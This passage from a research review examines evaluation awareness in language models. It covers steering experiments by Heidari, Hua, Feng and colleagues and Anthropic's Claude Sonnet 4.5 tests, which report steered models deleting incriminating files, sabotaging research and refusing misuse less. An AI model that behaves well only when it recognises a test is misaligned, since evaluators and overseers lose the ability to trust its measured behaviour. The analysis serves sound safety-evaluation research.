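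The strict judge is clearly the better of the two, although nobody compared either with human readers. Anthropic's tests produced a similar disagreement. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, one measure showed more stated awareness than in recent models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed less.

### Steering by model, layer and training stage

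Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models along the probe's direction. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average judge score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The effect came from a narrow band of layers in Qwen3-8B. It varied irregularly in Qwen3-32B, where some combinations of layer and steering strength produced empty responses.

A developer would want to steer the model away from "evaluation", but the unsteered averages were only 0.03 to 0.07 on the 3-point scale, so steering could hardly lower them. None of the 3,374 steering runs used a random direction, so the study can't show how much of the increase from steering towards "evaluation" came from disturbing the model's activations in general. Steering towards prompts about an "AI evaluator" may also just make the model write about evaluation, much as injecting a concept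 can make a model say the corresponding word.

The effect also depended on training, which the researchers followed through the published stages of the Olmo models. The probe's direction changed when the base model was trained on example conversations. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after this stage was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the larger one. The direction then stayed almost the same through the later stages, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 or above.

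The response to steering changed between training stages even though the direction stayed stable. In the smaller model, the largest effect grew from stage to stage. The paper's abstract describes this as the general pattern, but in the 32-billion-parameter model the base version responded most, the next two stages responded less, and the response partly recovered in the final reasoning version. A layer and dose that work in one version of a model may therefore fail in the next.

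### A model known to behave differently in tests

Researchers who steer a model against test awareness usually don't know how it would behave if it didn't recognize the test. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda avoided this problem by using a model organism, a model that researchers give a known property to study it. Theirs behaves differently in tests and in deployment. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, report that steering made this model behave in tests more as it does in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a cue that it was a test.

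This is a positive control for the whole experiment. The right answer is the model's known behaviour in deployment, and the steering moved the model towards it. The cue stayed in the prompt, so a change in the visible evidence can't explain the result.

A model trained to behave differently when it recognises a test has limits like those of a trained reporter. The special training may link recognition to behaviour more strongly or simply than ordinary training does, so steering that breaks this link may leave another model's recognition intact. A closer control would be a version of the model under study, trained so that its behaviour depends only weakly on whether it is being tested.

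### Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model to describe how it was tested, gives a detailed account of steering against test awareness. Anthropic used 14 vectors. Ten were features of the model's activations, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one.

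The first test had 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced these mentions. With some vectors, the model also began to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

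As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of the test by less and never led to misbehaviour, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the largest effects. But the random feature vectors matched only the other feature vectors in length. The four vectors from prompt pairs had no matched control, because Anthropic had not adjusted them to a common length.

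Results are harder to interpret when the measured rate of misbehaviour is close to zero. If a vector raised the true rate of misbehaviour to 1%, a test with 100 independent scenarios would still show no misbehaviour 37% of the time.

In one case, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but the steered model deleted them. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the unsteered model refused partly because it had silently recognised the test. It also considers that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, because the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, and unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do discuss it.

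The results varied between tests:

| Test | Mentions without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for unethical acts (100 scenarios) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic interprets the small effects in the last two tests as signs that the model is genuinely fairly well aligned. They are some evidence for this, because the same vectors changed behaviour in the first test. But a vector that works in one kind of scenario may not remove recognition in another. In the financial test, mentions of being tested were already rare and fell further only with some vectors, so there is little evidence that steering changed recognition there.

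In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, almost every vector eliminated mentions of the test, and misbehaviour rose further than in the final model, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate. The scenarios and the steering can therefore reveal misbehaviour in a closely related model. The smaller rise in the final version could mean that its good behaviour depends less on recognising tests, as Anthropic suggests, or that the same steering removes less of its recognition.

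Anthropic also steered the model during 50 longer conversations in which another model tried to draw it into bad behaviour. Anthropic had to steer more weakly to keep the model coherent. The model tended to show more concerning behaviour under the steering settings where it mentioned being tested less often. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Recognising the test may lead the model both to mention it and to behave better, or writing about the test may itself make the model behave better.

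### When steering weakens refusal directly

Steering could also change behaviour without changing recognition, if the vector overlaps with the model's representation of refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors may mix test awareness with good behaviour, but thinks this is less likely because the prompts and feature labels don't refer to good or bad conduct. Feng and colleagues' results weaken that argument.

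Feng and colleagues studied individual neurons in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. They ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between sentences in which the model suspected a test and the rest of its reasoning. They then held the top-ranked neurons at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning.

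For comparison, they steered the same model with a direction derived from Hua and colleagues' 16 prompt pairs. The table shows refusals and mentions of a test on two sets of harmful requests, AgentHarm and SorryBench. The neuron results are for 10,000 neurons on AgentHarm and 20,000 on SorryBench, where refusal fell about as far as it did with steering.

| Condition | AgentHarm: refuses | AgentHarm: mentions a test | SorryBench: refuses | SorryBench: mentions a test |
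|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 14.0% | 59.4% | 9.2% |
| Steering | 23.1% | 11.0% | 51.7% | 3.5% |
| Neurons held at average | 22.3% | 1.5% | 50.4% | 0.0% |

On AgentHarm, steering clearly reduced refusal, but the fall in mentions could be due to chance (p = 0.073). An experimenter who used mentions as the manipulation check might have concluded that the steering had failed. The neuron intervention reduced refusal by about as much and nearly eliminated mentions. So the number of mentions doesn't predict how much behaviour will change.

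The missing mentions explain little of the change in refusal. Feng and colleagues selected SorryBench questions on which QwQ-32B mentioned no test either before or after the neuron intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons at their average lowered refusal on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to 30,000 random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. The intervention removed no mentions of a test here, so the effect must have come from something else inside the model.

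To find out how much of the effect came from refusal itself, the researchers built a refusal direction at each layer from requests the model usually refused and requests it usually complied with. They then repeated the neuron intervention but restored whatever it had removed along that direction. Intervening on 10,000 neurons had lowered the refusal rate from 59.7% to 54.0%, and the restoration raised it to 57.3%.

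About 57% of the fall therefore came through the refusal direction (95% interval 35% to 83%). The loss of text about tests explained at most about 4%, and the remaining 39% could come from weaker recognition or other internal changes. The refusal share might be larger, because a single direction per layer may not capture everything that leads the model to refuse.

Only three of the 147 sentences used to find the neurons explicitly mentioned refusing, but these neurons were four to six times as likely as random ones to add vectors strongly aligned with the refusal direction. Vectors derived from text about tests can therefore affect refusal even if that text doesn't mention good or bad behaviour.

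It is harder to say whether the overlap is a confound. These neurons might support refusal of any harmful request, so that disabling them would make the model less cautious whether or not it recognized a test. Or recognizing a test might make the model refuse through these neurons, in which case the refusal component is part of the effect developers want to measure. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by comparing how much the neurons contribute to refusal on equally harmful requests that the model does and does not take for tests. If they contribute more when the model suspects a test, the second explanation is more plausible.

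The same question applies to Anthropic's later results. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as saying that steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. Weaker refusal would produce this pattern even if the model recognised tests as well as before.

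Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may help with misuse more readily in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, including from real users. Steering would then disable a safeguard that normally works in deployment, and tests run with steering would overstate the risk.

### Measuring recognition while the steering is on

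A lower average probe score on tests does not by itself show that steering has reduced recognition. Suppose the score averages 5 on tests and 3 on ordinary requests, and steering subtracts 2 at every token. The averages become 3 and 1. Tests now score as ordinary requests did before, but the gap is still 2, so a probe at that layer separates the two as well as before. Later layers might process tests as they would ordinary requests because of the lower score, or they might still use the difference.

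The experimenter should therefore measure the gap between tests and matched ordinary requests in later layers. Holding neurons at a fixed value can reduce the gap directly, because they can no longer respond differently to the two kinds of prompt. Feng and colleagues checked their intervention with a separate probe, built from questions about whether a text came from testing or deployment. On passages where QwQ-32B had mentioned a test, with the text held constant, the probe's score fell by 4.09 when they intervened on 30,000 selected neurons and by 0.48 when they intervened on random ones.

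Keeping the text constant was a good control, because the probe couldn't simply be reacting to the missing mentions. But on the prompts alone, before the model had written anything, the score fell by 1.98 with the selected neurons and by 1.07 with random ones, so general disturbance could account for more than half of that fall. All the texts also came from runs in which the model had mentioned a test, so the results show a lower score on those texts but not whether the model had become worse at telling tests from ordinary requests.

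Anthropic's own accounts suggest that models often still recognise a test when they don't mention it. In Mowshowitz's summary of the Opus 4.6 results, steering reduced stated awareness but often had little effect on unstated awareness. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of scenarios. The model had often said it was in a test, and because the scenarios were variations on only three stories, Anthropic expected it to recognise the rest without saying so. The 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also describes significant awareness that the models don't always state.

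An experimenter can also measure recognition by asking the steered model, in a separate copy of each conversation, how likely it is that the conversation is a test, and doing the same for matched ordinary conversations. Steering may lower all the answers, so the useful measure is how well they separate tests from ordinary conversations. The question can detect a loss of recognition only if the unsteered model's answers separate the two well. If the steered model's answers don't, steering may have damaged its ability to judge conversations in general. Asking it to make an unrelated distinction, such as whether the user is a beginner or an expert, would test for that.
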